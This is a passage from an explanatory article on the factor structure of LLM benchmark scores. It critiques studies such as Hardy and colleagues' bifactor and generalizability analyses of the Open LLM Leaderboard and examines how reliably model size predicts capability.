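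The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on agentic tests such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and the top tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It fits Anthropic's reputation for prioritising agentic coding, which makes it more credible than its size alone would.

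*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found something similar in a newer dataset, where two components were enough to describe the scores well. The first tracks general capability. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet score higher on the second than GPT-5.5, a far stronger model. Competition mathematics is again at one end of the second component, but agentic search tests are now at the same end, so the two studies' results don't match exactly.

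Other recent studies find a larger first dimension.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | created since 2023 | PCA | about 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | bifactor | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | factor analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | PCA | 79% |
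| Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |

These shares aren't directly comparable. PCA tends to give higher figures than factor analysis, as in the example. Epoch AI's benchmarks are unusually varied, covering video, computer use and games, which lowers its share. The 19 models in the last row range from Llama 2 to OpenAI's o1-preview, and such a wide range of overall ability raises the correlations between all the benchmarks, and so the share.

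Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. This fall is at most suggestive, because the first group has only eight models and the second only four. With four models, at most three components can have nonzero variance, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even in pure noise.

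Zhu's data seem to contain a small amount of real structure beyond the dominant first factor. The 96 rows are settings of frontier models from a July 2026 snapshot, some of them the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Parallel analysis kept only one factor and so missed this structure. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid or agentic work, three factors predicted better than one, reducing the squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. This was true for the linear prediction methods, which did best, but one factor did better for methods that use decision trees.

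None of this explains why one dimension dominates, but Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Krakauer similarly distinguishes "psychometric" g, a statistical summary of correlations, from "psychological" g, a cause that produces them. Kearns adds a third possibility, that the factor is largely a proxy for model size.

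### Six structures for the Open LLM Leaderboard

The studies so far mostly let the data suggest the factors. Hardy and colleagues use confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher first specifies which items depend on which factors and then checks how well the resulting correlations match the observed ones. They compare six structures on item-level answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard:

- **Independent factors:** each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the others.
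- **One general factor:** every item measures the same ability.
- **Hierarchical:** each benchmark has its own ability, and a general factor drives all six.
- **Correlated factors:** each benchmark has its own ability, and these can correlate freely.
- **Bifactor:** each item depends on a general factor and on its benchmark's specific factor, all of them uncorrelated.
- **Correlated bifactor:** the same, but the specific factors can correlate with each other.

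Fitting thousands of items at once would take too much computation. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small random set of items from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to it, and repeated this 400 times. They used two estimation methods and averaged the results with a regression that accounts for differences between the draws.

Three of the measures in the table below, RMSEA, SRMR and CFI, assess how well a model fits the observed correlations. RMSEA is the misfit per degree of freedom, and SRMR is the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations. The usual thresholds are at most 0.06 for RMSEA, at most 0.08 for SRMR and at least 0.95 for CFI. The other two, AUC and MAE, assess predictions of held-out answers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level.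 MAE is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual result (0 or 1).

| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR | Held-out AUC | Held-out MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Hierarchical | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
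| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The correlated bifactor reproduces the correlations best, and likelihood-ratio tests preferred it to the plain bifactor in every draw. Hardy and colleagues still chose the plain bifactor because it balances fit, prediction, simplicity and ease of interpretation. They treat the correlated version as a check on how much extra flexibility can improve fit, and they expect it would fit even better with larger sets of items without being any closer to the truth.

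Neither held-out prediction nor fit alone would be enough to pick the bifactor model. Independent factors predict held-out answers about as well, because a model's other answers on a benchmark already provide a lot of information about its next one. But independent factors can't explain why benchmarks correlate, so their CFI is only 0.34, which rules them out.

The case against the correlated structures is weaker than it looks in the table. Hardy and colleagues warn that flexible structures overfit, but the correlated-factors structure is less flexible than the bifactor. It adds only 15 correlations to the independent-factors structure, whereas the bifactor adds a second loading for every item. It also includes independent factors as a special case, yet its AUC drops from 0.95 to 0.73. A problem in estimating the models' factor levels seems at least as likely an explanation as overfitting.

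All six structures also miss the usual thresholds for CFI and SRMR. Hardy and colleagues reply that researchers calibrated these thresholds on samples of 200 to 500 with fewer than 30 items, and that RMSEA in particular can be sensitive to trivial errors in a sample of about 4,000. This is fair, but the point about RMSEA doesn't help the bifactor, which already meets that threshold. Its SRMR of 0.11 means its predicted correlations are typically off by about 0.11, which isn't trivial. The bifactor is the best compromise among the six, but it doesn't fit the data closely.

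### How reliable are the specific factors?

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each factor can be measured on test data, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). These are the median values across draws.

| Factor | Independent factors | Bifactor |
|---|---|---|
| General | – | 0.85 |
| IFEval | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BBH | 0.62 | 0.25 |
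| GPQA | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| MuSR | 0.32 | 0.29 |

MMLU-Pro and BBH are fairly reliable when each has its own factor, but most of that reliability disappears once the general factor is added, so they mainly measure $g$. GPQA and MuSR have low reliability under every structure, which suggests that their items give a weak signal. This is expected for GPQA, because most models score close to the guessing rate. A flat trend in the GPQA or MuSR factor is therefore weak evidence, as it is for raw GPQA scores.

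These values apply to small draws of items, and longer tests are more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a test with a reliability of 0.29 would reach $10 \times 0.29 / (1 + 9 \times 0.29) \approx 0.80$ with ten times as many similar items. Combining hundreds of draws, as Hardy and colleagues do for their final estimates, should therefore increase reliability. But the formula assumes that errors on different items are independent, and repeated questions in GPQA would violate that assumption.

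### Objections to the bifactor model

In research on human test-takers, bifactor models tend to overestimate the size of the general factor. Each item has two loadings, so the model can fit small correlations that have nothing to do with ability, such as those between similarly worded questions. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody has studied whether it also happens with language models. They present the bifactor model as a simple way to split up the correlations, not as the true organisation of abilities.

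The general factor has a reliability of between 0.82 and 0.89 in all four structures that include one, so it doesn't depend on the bifactor's particular form. But a reliable factor may not be a capability, since a shared tendency to follow the answer format would also be reliable. The comparison of structures also treats fine-tuned copies of the same base model as separate observations, and Hardy and colleagues correct for this only in their later analyses.

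They tested the role of flexibility directly by repeatedly shuffling items between benchmarks at random, keeping the number per benchmark the same, and refitting the structures each time. If the benchmark labels carry real information, shuffling should make the fit much worse. A single general factor doesn't use the labels, so its CFI is 0.760 with or without shuffling. The last column below shows how much of each structure's improvement over that single factor disappears after shuffling.

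| Structure | CFI, true labels | CFI, shuffled labels | Share of improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0.803 | 0.778 | 58% |
| Correlated factors | 0.804 | 0.779 | 57% |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 | 55% |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.886 | 0.869 | 13% |

A bifactor model with meaningless groups still beats a single factor. Nearly half of the plain bifactor's advantage comes from flexibility, compared with 87% for the correlated bifactor. This difference is a better reason to prefer the plain bifactor than the held-out predictions are. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels only partly explain what the items share beyond $g$, and that influences such as marking artefacts probably affect items across benchmarks.

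The correlations between items that remained under every factor model support the same conclusion. For each pair of items, Hardy and colleagues computed a modification index, which tests whether the fit would improve if the two could stay correlated after accounting for the factors. Overall, items from different benchmarks were more strongly correlated than the six structures predicted. The main exception was MuSR and IFEval, where the correlations were weaker than predicted.

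A trait missing from the model could produce such links. If the trait has a variance of 1 and affects two items with strengths $b_1$ and $b_2$, it adds $b_1 b_2$ to their covariance, so strengths of 0.3 and 0.4 would add 0.12. A modification index can detect this added covariance but can't identify the trait. Hardy and colleagues take the links as a warning against treating benchmark totals as clean measurements, but argue that the general factor is real because it stays stable across different sets of items. That stability rules out a factor that depends on a few odd questions, but not a trait that affects questions throughout the leaderboard, such as one that comes from how developers tune their models.

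## How much does a raw trend depend on who built, tuned and submitted the models?

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, raw scores rise by about 11 points on average when model size increases tenfold. But this slope varies between benchmarks, builders and architectures, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Both figures follow from variances that Hardy and colleagues published, as worked out below.

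Models of the same size can score very differently. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, Qwen3 14B scored 0.815, while Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which also has 14 billion parameters, scored 0.336. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because another model's score varied only between 0.770 and 0.796 over five runs. Larger models still tended to score higher among the 34 entries with a known size.

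### Pseudo-replication

A leaderboard with thousands of rows doesn't provide thousands of independent tests of how model size affects capability. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) defines pseudoreplication as statistical testing with unreplicated treatments or with replicates that aren't independent, and reports it in 27% of 176 experimental studies. Nested samples are a common cause (Lazic, 2010, *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*). Fine-tunes of the same base model are nested samples because they inherit most of their abilities from it.

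*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) includes a family tree of 21 public models that share the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. Developers trained only six from scratch, and the other 15 descend from those six. Llemma, for example, is a fine-tune of CodeLlama, which is a fine-tune of Llama 2. A scaling fit that includes all 21 has at most six independent results at that size.

Suppose one developer releases a 7-billion-parameter model, another releases a 70-billion-parameter model, and users submit 50 fine-tunes of each. Scores vary between base models of equal size with a standard deviation of 5 points because of differences in training recipe, and between fine-tunes of the same base model with a standard deviation of 2 points. The slope is the gap between the two groups' average scores. Ordinary regression estimates its standard error from the scatter within each group,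 which gives $\sqrt{2 \times 2^2/50} = 0.4$ points. The true standard error is about $\sqrt{2 \times 5^2} = 7.1$ points, because the data contain only one recipe at each size. Adding more fine-tunes of the same two models would shrink the estimated error but barely change the true one.

Pseudo-replication can also shift the fitted trend line. If one base model is unusually good for its size and has 500 fine-tunes on the leaderboard, a simple fit counts its recipe 500 times.

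*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that the models on this leaderboard are not independent of one another. It compared the answers of 349 of them to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture.

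Models that shared neither company nor architecture still agreed about 40% of the time, so grouping by company and architecture can't remove all of the dependence. But shared training doesn't explain all of this agreement. Two independently trained models can choose the same plausible wrong option, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will both be marked as making the same mistake.

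### Dividing up the variance

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s to work out how much test scores depend on the conditions of testing. The analyst decides what the scores should distinguish, such as students or models, and lists the kinds of conditions, called facets, that could reasonably have been different, such as the examiner or the set of questions. The analyst then estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each facet and from combinations of them.

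In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulates three language models marking 120 texts by language learners, with four wordings of the instructions and five repeats of every mark. When the model and wording stay the same, agreement between repeats is high, at 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of a single mark is only 0.74 once the choice of model and wording counts as a source of error, mainly because the models disagree about which texts are better. Repeating the mark five times raises reliability only to 0.78 because the extra repeats, like the extra fine-tunes, reduce a source of error that was already small. Taking one mark from each of the three models raises it to 0.87.

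Hardy and colleagues applied the method to the leaderboard with four facets. They model a submission's score on one benchmark as

$$s = \mu + u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + \text{interactions} + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, each $u$ is the amount by which a group is above or below it, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The letters stand for architecture, benchmark, contributor and deployment type. The table gives their estimates, with 95% intervals from a Bayesian version of the same model. The last column is the square root of each variance.

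| Facet | What defines a group | Groups | Share of variance | 95% interval | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The test | 6 | 43% | 25–79% | 12.2 |
| Contributor | The submitting account, plus whether the model and its base model are still available | 878 | 9% | 3–13% | 5.5 |
| Architecture | Base architecture and generation | 119 | 4% | 2–10% | 3.8 |
| Deployment type | Kind of tuning, chat template, mixture of experts, merging and numerical precision | 61 | 2% | 0–6% | 2.6 |

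Interactions, which are effects that depend on the combination of groups, account for another 27% of the variance, and the residual accounts for 15%. Deployment type, for example, explains only 2% by itself, but its interaction with the benchmark explains 5%, because the same tuning can raise the score on one benchmark and lower it on another.

The largest interaction, at 8%, is between contributor, architecture and deployment type. Many such combinations probably contain only one or two models, so this term is hard to tell apart from differences between individual models. For this reason, Hardy and colleagues treat the higher-order interactions as descriptive.

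The benchmark's share of the variance mostly reflects difficulty, which raises or lowers every model's score on a test by the same amount and so can't change a ranking. When that share is excluded, contributor accounts for 15% of the remaining variance, architecture for 7% and deployment type for 3%.

If we count the residual and everything that varies by benchmark as error, these components imply a reliability of about 0.48 for ranking groups of models on one benchmark and about 0.85 for ranking them on the average of six. Smaller studies can be much less informative. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models on four safety benchmarks under four scaffolds (the prompts and code around a model) and found a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a worthless ranking to a good one.

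The small number of groups also explains why the interval for the benchmark share is so wide. A variance estimated from six normally distributed values has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. This uncertainty alone would give the benchmark share a range of 23% to 82%, close to the Bayesian result.

### How firm is the contributor result?

The intervals for contributor and architecture overlap, but we can't infer much from this about which share is larger. All the shares are divided by the same total, so uncertainty about the benchmarks moves the other shares up and down together.

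The checks on grouping are more useful. Hardy and colleagues refitted the model without the interactions, using finer and coarser groups. The numbers of groups are in brackets.

| Facet | Finest | As above | Coarsest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 46.4% (6) | 47.2% (6) | 46.8% (6) |
| Contributor | 15.8% (1,163) | 13.8% (878) | 13.8% (714) |
| Architecture | 11.0% (1,120) | 10.1% (119) | 9.2% (54) |
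| Deployment type | 2.3% (74) | 3.8% (61) | 3.5% (7) |

The facets rank in the same order every time. The coarsest grouping, which identifies contributors by account name alone, gives the same 13.8%, so the result doesn't depend on the records of whether models are still available.

The size of contributor's lead is less certain. Contributor explains about twice as much variance as architecture in the full model, but only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much here. Hardy and colleagues state that contributor consistently explains more than architecture, deployment type and their interaction combined, but in the middle column architecture and deployment type add up to 13.9%, so contributor at best ties with them.

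### Contributor variance is partly skill

A contributor's models may score well because the contributor has better data, more computing power or a better training recipe. Hardy and colleagues therefore argue that contributor variance is noise only for some questions. It is a nuisance for someone judging an architecture, since a skilled team can make a mediocre architecture look good, but worth studying for someone who wants to know which training methods work.

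For a scaling law, contributors' skill biases the slope only if it varies with model size.

However, the contributor facet covers not only skill but also differences in documentation and anything else that an account's models have in common. The variance decomposition can't separate the effect of an excellent recipe from that of training on the test questions, so the 9% is an upper limit on what skill contributes through this term.

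When Hardy and colleagues estimated latent abilities instead of using raw scores, and controlled for model size and deployment type, contributor still explained 3.0% of the variance. This isn't directly comparable with the 9%, because the variance in latent abilities differs from the variance in raw scores, but it suggests that some of the difference between contributors remains after these controls.

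### Letting the slope vary

So far, the groups differ only in their level. Hardy and colleagues next added model size and gave every group its own slope as well:

$$s = \mu + \beta x + \sum_S (u_S + v_S x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters in billions, $\beta$ is the average slope, and $v_S$ is the difference between a group's slope and that average. The sum runs over the four facets and their interactions. Adding the size terms cut the residual variance by 36%, from 52.0 to 33.2, though some of that reduction would come from the extra flexibility of so many slopes.

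They summarise the result with three numbers, where $\sigma^2_{\text{slope}}$ is the total variance of the $v_S$ terms:

- **Signal-to-noise ratio:** $\beta^2/\sigma^2_{\text{slope}} = 1.12$.
- **Slope reliability:** $\beta^2/(\beta^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{slope}}) = 0.53$.
- **Coefficient of variation:** $\sigma_{\text{slope}}/|\beta| = 0.944$.

All three contain the same information because each follows from the ratio of $\beta$ to $\sigma_{\text{slope}}$. Hardy and colleagues conclude that an average scaling law would be misleading.

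We can convert these ratios back into leaderboard points using the published components, although Hardy and colleagues do not state the results. The slope variances sum to about 106, so the standard deviation of the slope is $\sqrt{106} \approx 10.3$ points per tenfold increase in parameters. The average slope is then $\sqrt{1.12 \times 106} \approx 10.9$ points.

| Source of variation in the slope | Share of slope variance | Standard deviation (points per tenfold increase) |
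|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 30% | 5.7 |
| Contributor | 17% | 4.2 |
| Architecture | 13% | 3.7 |
| Deployment type | 3% | 1.8 |
| All interactions | 37% | 6.2 |

A context here is one combination of benchmark, contributor, architecture and deployment type. If slopes are normally distributed across contexts, which is an assumption of the statistical model, about 14% of contexts have a negative slope, meaning that larger models would score worse in them.

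That figure is probably too high. A benchmark that is too hard for most models will have a flat slope, not a negative one, so the real distribution probably has a shorter lower tail than the normal curve. Much of the variation between benchmarks also reflects their different floors and loadings, not how fast abilities grow.

The reliability of 0.53 applies to the slope on a single benchmark in a single context, not to the leaderboard average that people usually plot. In generalizability theory, an analyst can treat a facet as fixed if the conclusion only has to hold for the groups already in the data. In Kishore's example, treating the three models as fixed raises the reliability of the averaged marks from 0.93 to 0.98, but the conclusion then covers only those three models.

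Doing the same for the six benchmarks removes their own slope variance and divides their interactions with the other facets by six. By this calculation, the slope of the six-benchmark average has a standard deviation of about 7.4 points across contributors, architectures and deployment types. Its reliability is about 0.69, and the share of negative slopes falls to about one in fourteen. So the trend in the average is considerably more dependable than we would conclude from 0.53, but it still varies a lot depending on whose models we look at.

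The reliability of 0.53 is also uncertain because it is based on only six benchmarks. If we apply the same rule for six values to the benchmark slopes and hold everything else constant, it could be anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.58.

### Two assumptions behind the varying slopes

Hardy and colleagues assume that a group's slope is unrelated to its intercept, which is its level at $x = 0$, or 1 billion parameters. *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (2014), which describes the type of software they used, says that this assumption makes the results depend on where the predictor's zero lies, so it should ideally be limited to predictors with a meaningful zero. One billion parameters is just a convenient unit, and measuring size in millions would give a different fit.

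This affects their finding that the gap between contributors widens as models grow. Under the assumption, the variance between contributors at size $x$ is $5.35 + 17.75x^2$, so the standard deviation is 2.3 points at 1 billion parameters, 4.8 at 10 billion and 8.1 at 70 billion. But this formula always has its minimum at $x = 0$, which is 1 billion parameters. It cannot show a gap that narrows above that size, whatever the data, so the widening is partly a result of the assumption.

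Hardy and colleagues also fitted a version in which slopes and intercepts can correlate. The variance of contributor slopes rose from 17.75 to 38.53, exceeding the 33.00 for benchmark slopes. This fit was singular, meaning that the data couldn't determine all of its parameters, so they don't rely on it. Still, it casts doubt on whether benchmarks are the largest source of unstable slopes.

The second assumption is that the group effects are unrelated to model size. This is doubtful for contributors, since those with large models are often better resourced. Comparing different sizes from the same contributor is the best protection against this problem, but contributors have only about five models each on average, and those with a single model allow no such comparison. Some of the advantage of well-resourced contributors could therefore remain in the average slope of 11 points. Hardy and colleagues'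 de-noised slope has the same problem because it also includes a contributor effect.

### How much of the variance is due to size?

Hardy and colleagues answer this question with 13.5%, 26% or 40%, depending on what they count as an effect of size and what they compare it with.

| Share | Effect of size | Compared with | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | Average slope only | Average slope, differences in level and residual | How well does size predict a score if the benchmark could be any of the six? |
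| 26% | Average slope only | The same, without benchmark difficulty | How well does size predict which models score higher on a benchmark? |
| 40% | Average slope and all group slopes | All the variance in the model | How much variance passes through any term that contains size? |

The relevant figure for ranking models is 26%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between size and score. That is a useful correlation, but a smaller model can still often beat a larger one. Both of the lower figures omit the variance from group slopes, and including it would reduce the 13.5% to about 9%.

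The 40% is the easiest to misread. The published shares and variances imply that the models have an average log size equivalent to about 6.6 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 units. With these values, the 40% splits into three parts:

- About 9 percentage points come from the average slope.
- About 8 points come from groups having different slopes over the range of sizes in the data.
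- About 23 points come from the distance between the typical model and the 1-billion-parameter zero point.

The last part would exist even if every model had 6.6 billion parameters. The groups' lines have already spread apart at that size, and the formula counts the resulting differences in level as linked to size. Only about 18% of the variance therefore depends on models differing in size. This decomposition doesn't support claims as strong as those Hardy and colleagues make. They cite the 40% as confirmation that rankings without a control for size mainly reflect scale, and write that "size is nearly all you need" when noise dominates.

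## Does the trend with model size survive de-noising?

General ability still rises with model size after controlling for tuning and contributor, by 1.05 units per tenfold increase in parameters, while most benchmark-specific abilities hardly change. Hardy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.97 for this slope, compared with 0.53 for the raw slope. But the two figures cover different kinds of variation, so the gap is weak evidence that de-noising made the scaling law more dependable.

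### From answers to slopes

The raw analysis fitted lines to benchmark scores. The latent regression instead fits them to abilities inferred from answers to individual items. Its first layer is the bifactor model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on general ability $g$, a specific ability for that benchmark, and the item's difficulty. The second layer tries to explain each ability:

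$$\theta_{id} = \alpha_d + \beta_d x_i + \boldsymbol{\gamma}_d^{\top}\mathbf{w}_i + u_{c(i),d} + \varepsilon_{id}$$

Here $\theta_{id}$ is model $i$'s level on ability $d$ ($g$ or one of the six specific abilities), $x_i$ is the base-10 logarithm of its parameter count, and $\beta_d$ is the de-noised slope. The vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ records the type of tuning, whether the evaluation used a chat template (a format that marks the turns of a conversation), and whether the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A shift shared by all models from one contributor is $u_{c(i),d}$, and $\varepsilon_{id}$ is the residual.

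Hardy and colleagues fit both layers at once. Their algorithm samples plausible abilities given the current item parameters and slopes, adjusts both to fit those abilities, and repeats until the values settle. As in their comparison of factor structures, they use small random sets of items from each benchmark, this time with 500 draws. The final slope is the average across draws, weighted by one over the squared standard error, so a draw with a standard error of 0.05 counts four times as much as one with 0.10.

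| Ability | Slope per tenfold increase in size | Reliability | Implied standard deviation of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ($g$) | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| MMLU-Pro factor | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| MATH Level 5 factor | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| GPQA factor | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| MuSR factor | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| BBH factor | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| IFEval factor | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

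The last column follows from the other two, because reliability here is the squared slope divided by the sum of the squared slope and its variance.

A unit of $g$ has no obvious meaning, so we can express the trend as a change in the chance of answering an item correctly. In the earlier example, a model with $g = 1$ has a 62% chance. A model ten times larger, with the same tuning and contributor, would on average have $g = 2.05$ and an 89% chance on the same item.

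A slope near zero gets a low score in the reliability column even when we know it precisely, because the formula's numerator is the squared slope and its denominator includes the variance. The IFEval slope varies less than any other in the table, but its reliability is only 0.39. The GPQA and MuSR slopes also vary less than the slope of $g$, and the BBH slope varies only slightly more. Their reliabilities are low because their average slopes are very small compared with the variation.

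The MMLU-Pro factor differs in having both a sizeable slope and a lot of variation. If the slope is normally distributed across draws, about one draw in eight would give a negative value. Hardy and colleagues call this effect strong, and it makes sense that larger models store more facts, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are drawn.

### What the controls leave out

The regression has no term for architecture, although many accounts fine-tune the same base model. If 50 users each submit a fine-tune of one unusually good 7-billion-parameter model, the regression treats them as 50 separate contributors and doesn't account for their models sharing most of their training. The contributor effect corrects for pseudo-replication within an account, but mostly not between accounts. Hardy and colleagues mention that they could add architecture in the same way, and say they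 included only contributor because it was the dominant source of dependence.

The contributor control may also be narrower than the equation suggests. *mixedmirt {mirt}*, Chalmers's manual page for the software that Hardy and colleagues used, describes two dedicated inputs for effects on latent abilities, one for fixed effects and one for random effects. Their printed code puts size and tuning into the dedicated input for fixed effects, but puts contributor into a separate, more general input for random effects. If they ran the code as printed, each contributor would probably shift the odds of success on all items by the same amount. That would have much the same effect as a contributor effect on $g$, but the six specific abilities would have no contributor effects of their own.

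### Scaling as a vector

Hardy and colleagues call scaling "a vector, not a scalar", meaning that a tenfold increase in size has seven slopes, one for each ability. An item's total response to size combines two of them. For an item with general discrimination $a_0$ and specific discrimination $a_k$, the log-odds of a correct answer change by

$$a_0\beta_0 + a_k\beta_k$$

where $\beta_0$ is the slope of $g$ and $\beta_k$ is the slope of the benchmark's own factor. Suppose $a_0 = 1.5$, $a_k = 0.5$, and a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With ten times the parameters, the chance would rise to 82% for a BBH item, 83% for a GPQA item and 86% for an MMLU-Pro item. The BBH item improves almost as much as the MMLU-Pro item, even though the BBH-specific slope is slightly negative, because nearly all of the improvement comes through $g$. (Real GPQA items respond less than this, since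 most models score near the guessing rate.)

A flat specific slope therefore only means that scores rise about as fast as general ability predicts. Hardy and colleagues go further by interpreting the GPQA and BBH slopes as "diminishing returns for these complex reasoning skills". Their regression has one constant slope per ability, so it can't show diminishing returns. The specific factors are also poor measures of reasoning skill, because any reasoning that helps on several benchmarks counts towards $g$. In their lay summary, they make the narrower claim that reasoning-focused tests show much smaller gains after controlling for general ability.

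A benchmark's specific factor may have little variance left to explain, as BBH illustrates. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, fitted a single common factor to the six benchmark scores of 1,543 models on version 2 of the leaderboard. The factor accounted for 96% of the variance in BBH scores, 91% in MMLU-Pro scores and 71% in GPQA scores, though the GPQA share was 43% after rescaling for guessing. A benchmark that shares 96% of its variance with the others can have a flat specific factor even while its scores climb steeply.

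For IFEval, tuning matters far more than size. In the latent regression, using a chat template goes with an increase of 1.82 in the IFEval factor, with a reliability of 0.99, while a tenfold increase in size goes with a decrease of 0.08. If developers apply chat templates more often to large models than to small ones, and we simply fit IFEval scores to size, the estimated effect of size will include some of the template's benefit. The regression can remove this confounding because the leaderboard records both variables.

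Tuning is also associated with differences in $g$ that are large compared with the effect of size. Merged models score about 0.54 higher on $g$ than pretrained-only models of the same size, after the other controls. By the de-noised slope, a model would need about 3.3 times as many parameters to gain that much. Users tend to merge models that already score well, so this difference doesn't show that merging raises ability by that amount.

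Hardy and colleagues also suggest a trade-off between following instructions and the story-based reasoning in MuSR. Using the chat template is associated with a decrease of 1.03 in the MuSR factor, though with a reliability of only 0.47. Federiakin found that IFEval and MuSR scores were negatively correlated after accounting for the common factor (−0.16 on raw scores and −0.11 after the guessing correction). The two analyses use overlapping sets of models, so their results are not independent evidence of a trade-off. A chat template might also lower MuSR scores just by changing how a model responds to multiple-choice questions.

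A trade-off between MuSR and size has less support. The text of *AI Cartography* describes a small but significant negative relationship, while the table of slopes gives +0.04 with a reliability of 0.07. The safest conclusion is that size has no clear effect on the MuSR factor.

### Raw, bifactor-only and fully controlled trends

Hardy and colleagues plot performance against model size using raw leaderboard scores, abilities from the bifactor model alone, and abilities from the full regression. They describe the results for $g$ inconsistently, writing first that "the bifactor g" shows a trend as strong as the raw one, and then that the bifactor-only estimate shows a weaker relationship. The first statement probably refers to the full regression. If so, the raw and full-regression trends are about equally strong, and the bifactor-only trend is weaker.

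They conclude that failing to control for ecosystem noise weakens the apparent effect of scale. A simpler explanation is the way factor models estimate abilities. The usual estimate is a compromise between a model's answers and a prior expectation. In the bifactor-only version, the prior expectation is the same for every model, so the estimates shrink towards the overall average and the slope flattens. With a reliability of 0.85, the median they found for $g$, a true slope of 1.05 would become about 0.89. In the full regression, the prior expectation depends on each model's size, so the estimates shrink towards the fitted line and the slope stays at 1.05. The fully controlled trend would therefore look stronger even if tuning and contributors had no effect on scores. Averaging over 500 draws wouldn't change this, because the same shrinkage occurs in every draw.

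The plot can't show which trend is steepest either, because it heavily transforms the scores. Hardy and colleagues convert each latent ability into a proportion with the cumulative normal curve, rescale all the scores to run from 1 to 100, and take logarithms. The table shows how this changes abilities measured in standard deviations when the lowest and highest proportions are close to 0 and 1.

| Ability | Proportion | Rescaled score | Height on the plot (log10) | Rise from the previous row |
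|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 0.51 | |
| −1 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50.5 | 1.70 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 84.3 | 1.93 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 97.7 | 1.99 | 0.06 |

The same gain in ability looks about 11 times larger at the bottom of the plot than at the top. The steepness of a line also depends on the single best and worst models, since these set the range for the stretching. The plots show the direction of a trend, but we can't use them to measure its slope in ability or to compare steepness between versions.

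We can make a rough comparison without the plot. The models' log sizes have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a slope of 1.05 contributes a variance of $(1.05 \times 0.5)^2 \approx 0.28$ to $g$. Analysts usually fix the scale of an ability by setting either its total variance or its residual variance to 1. Size would then explain about 28% of the variance in $g$ under the first convention and roughly 20% under the second. For raw scores on a single benchmark, size explained 26% of the variance after excluding differences in benchmark difficulty. These percentages have different denominators, so small differences between them mean little, but they suggest that the trend is about as strong after de-noising as before.

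### What do 0.53 and 0.97 measure?

In their abstract, Hardy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.53 for the raw slope and 0.97 for the general-factor slope, which they call "highly stable across ecosystem controls". For the raw slope, the variance in the formula includes differences between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types.

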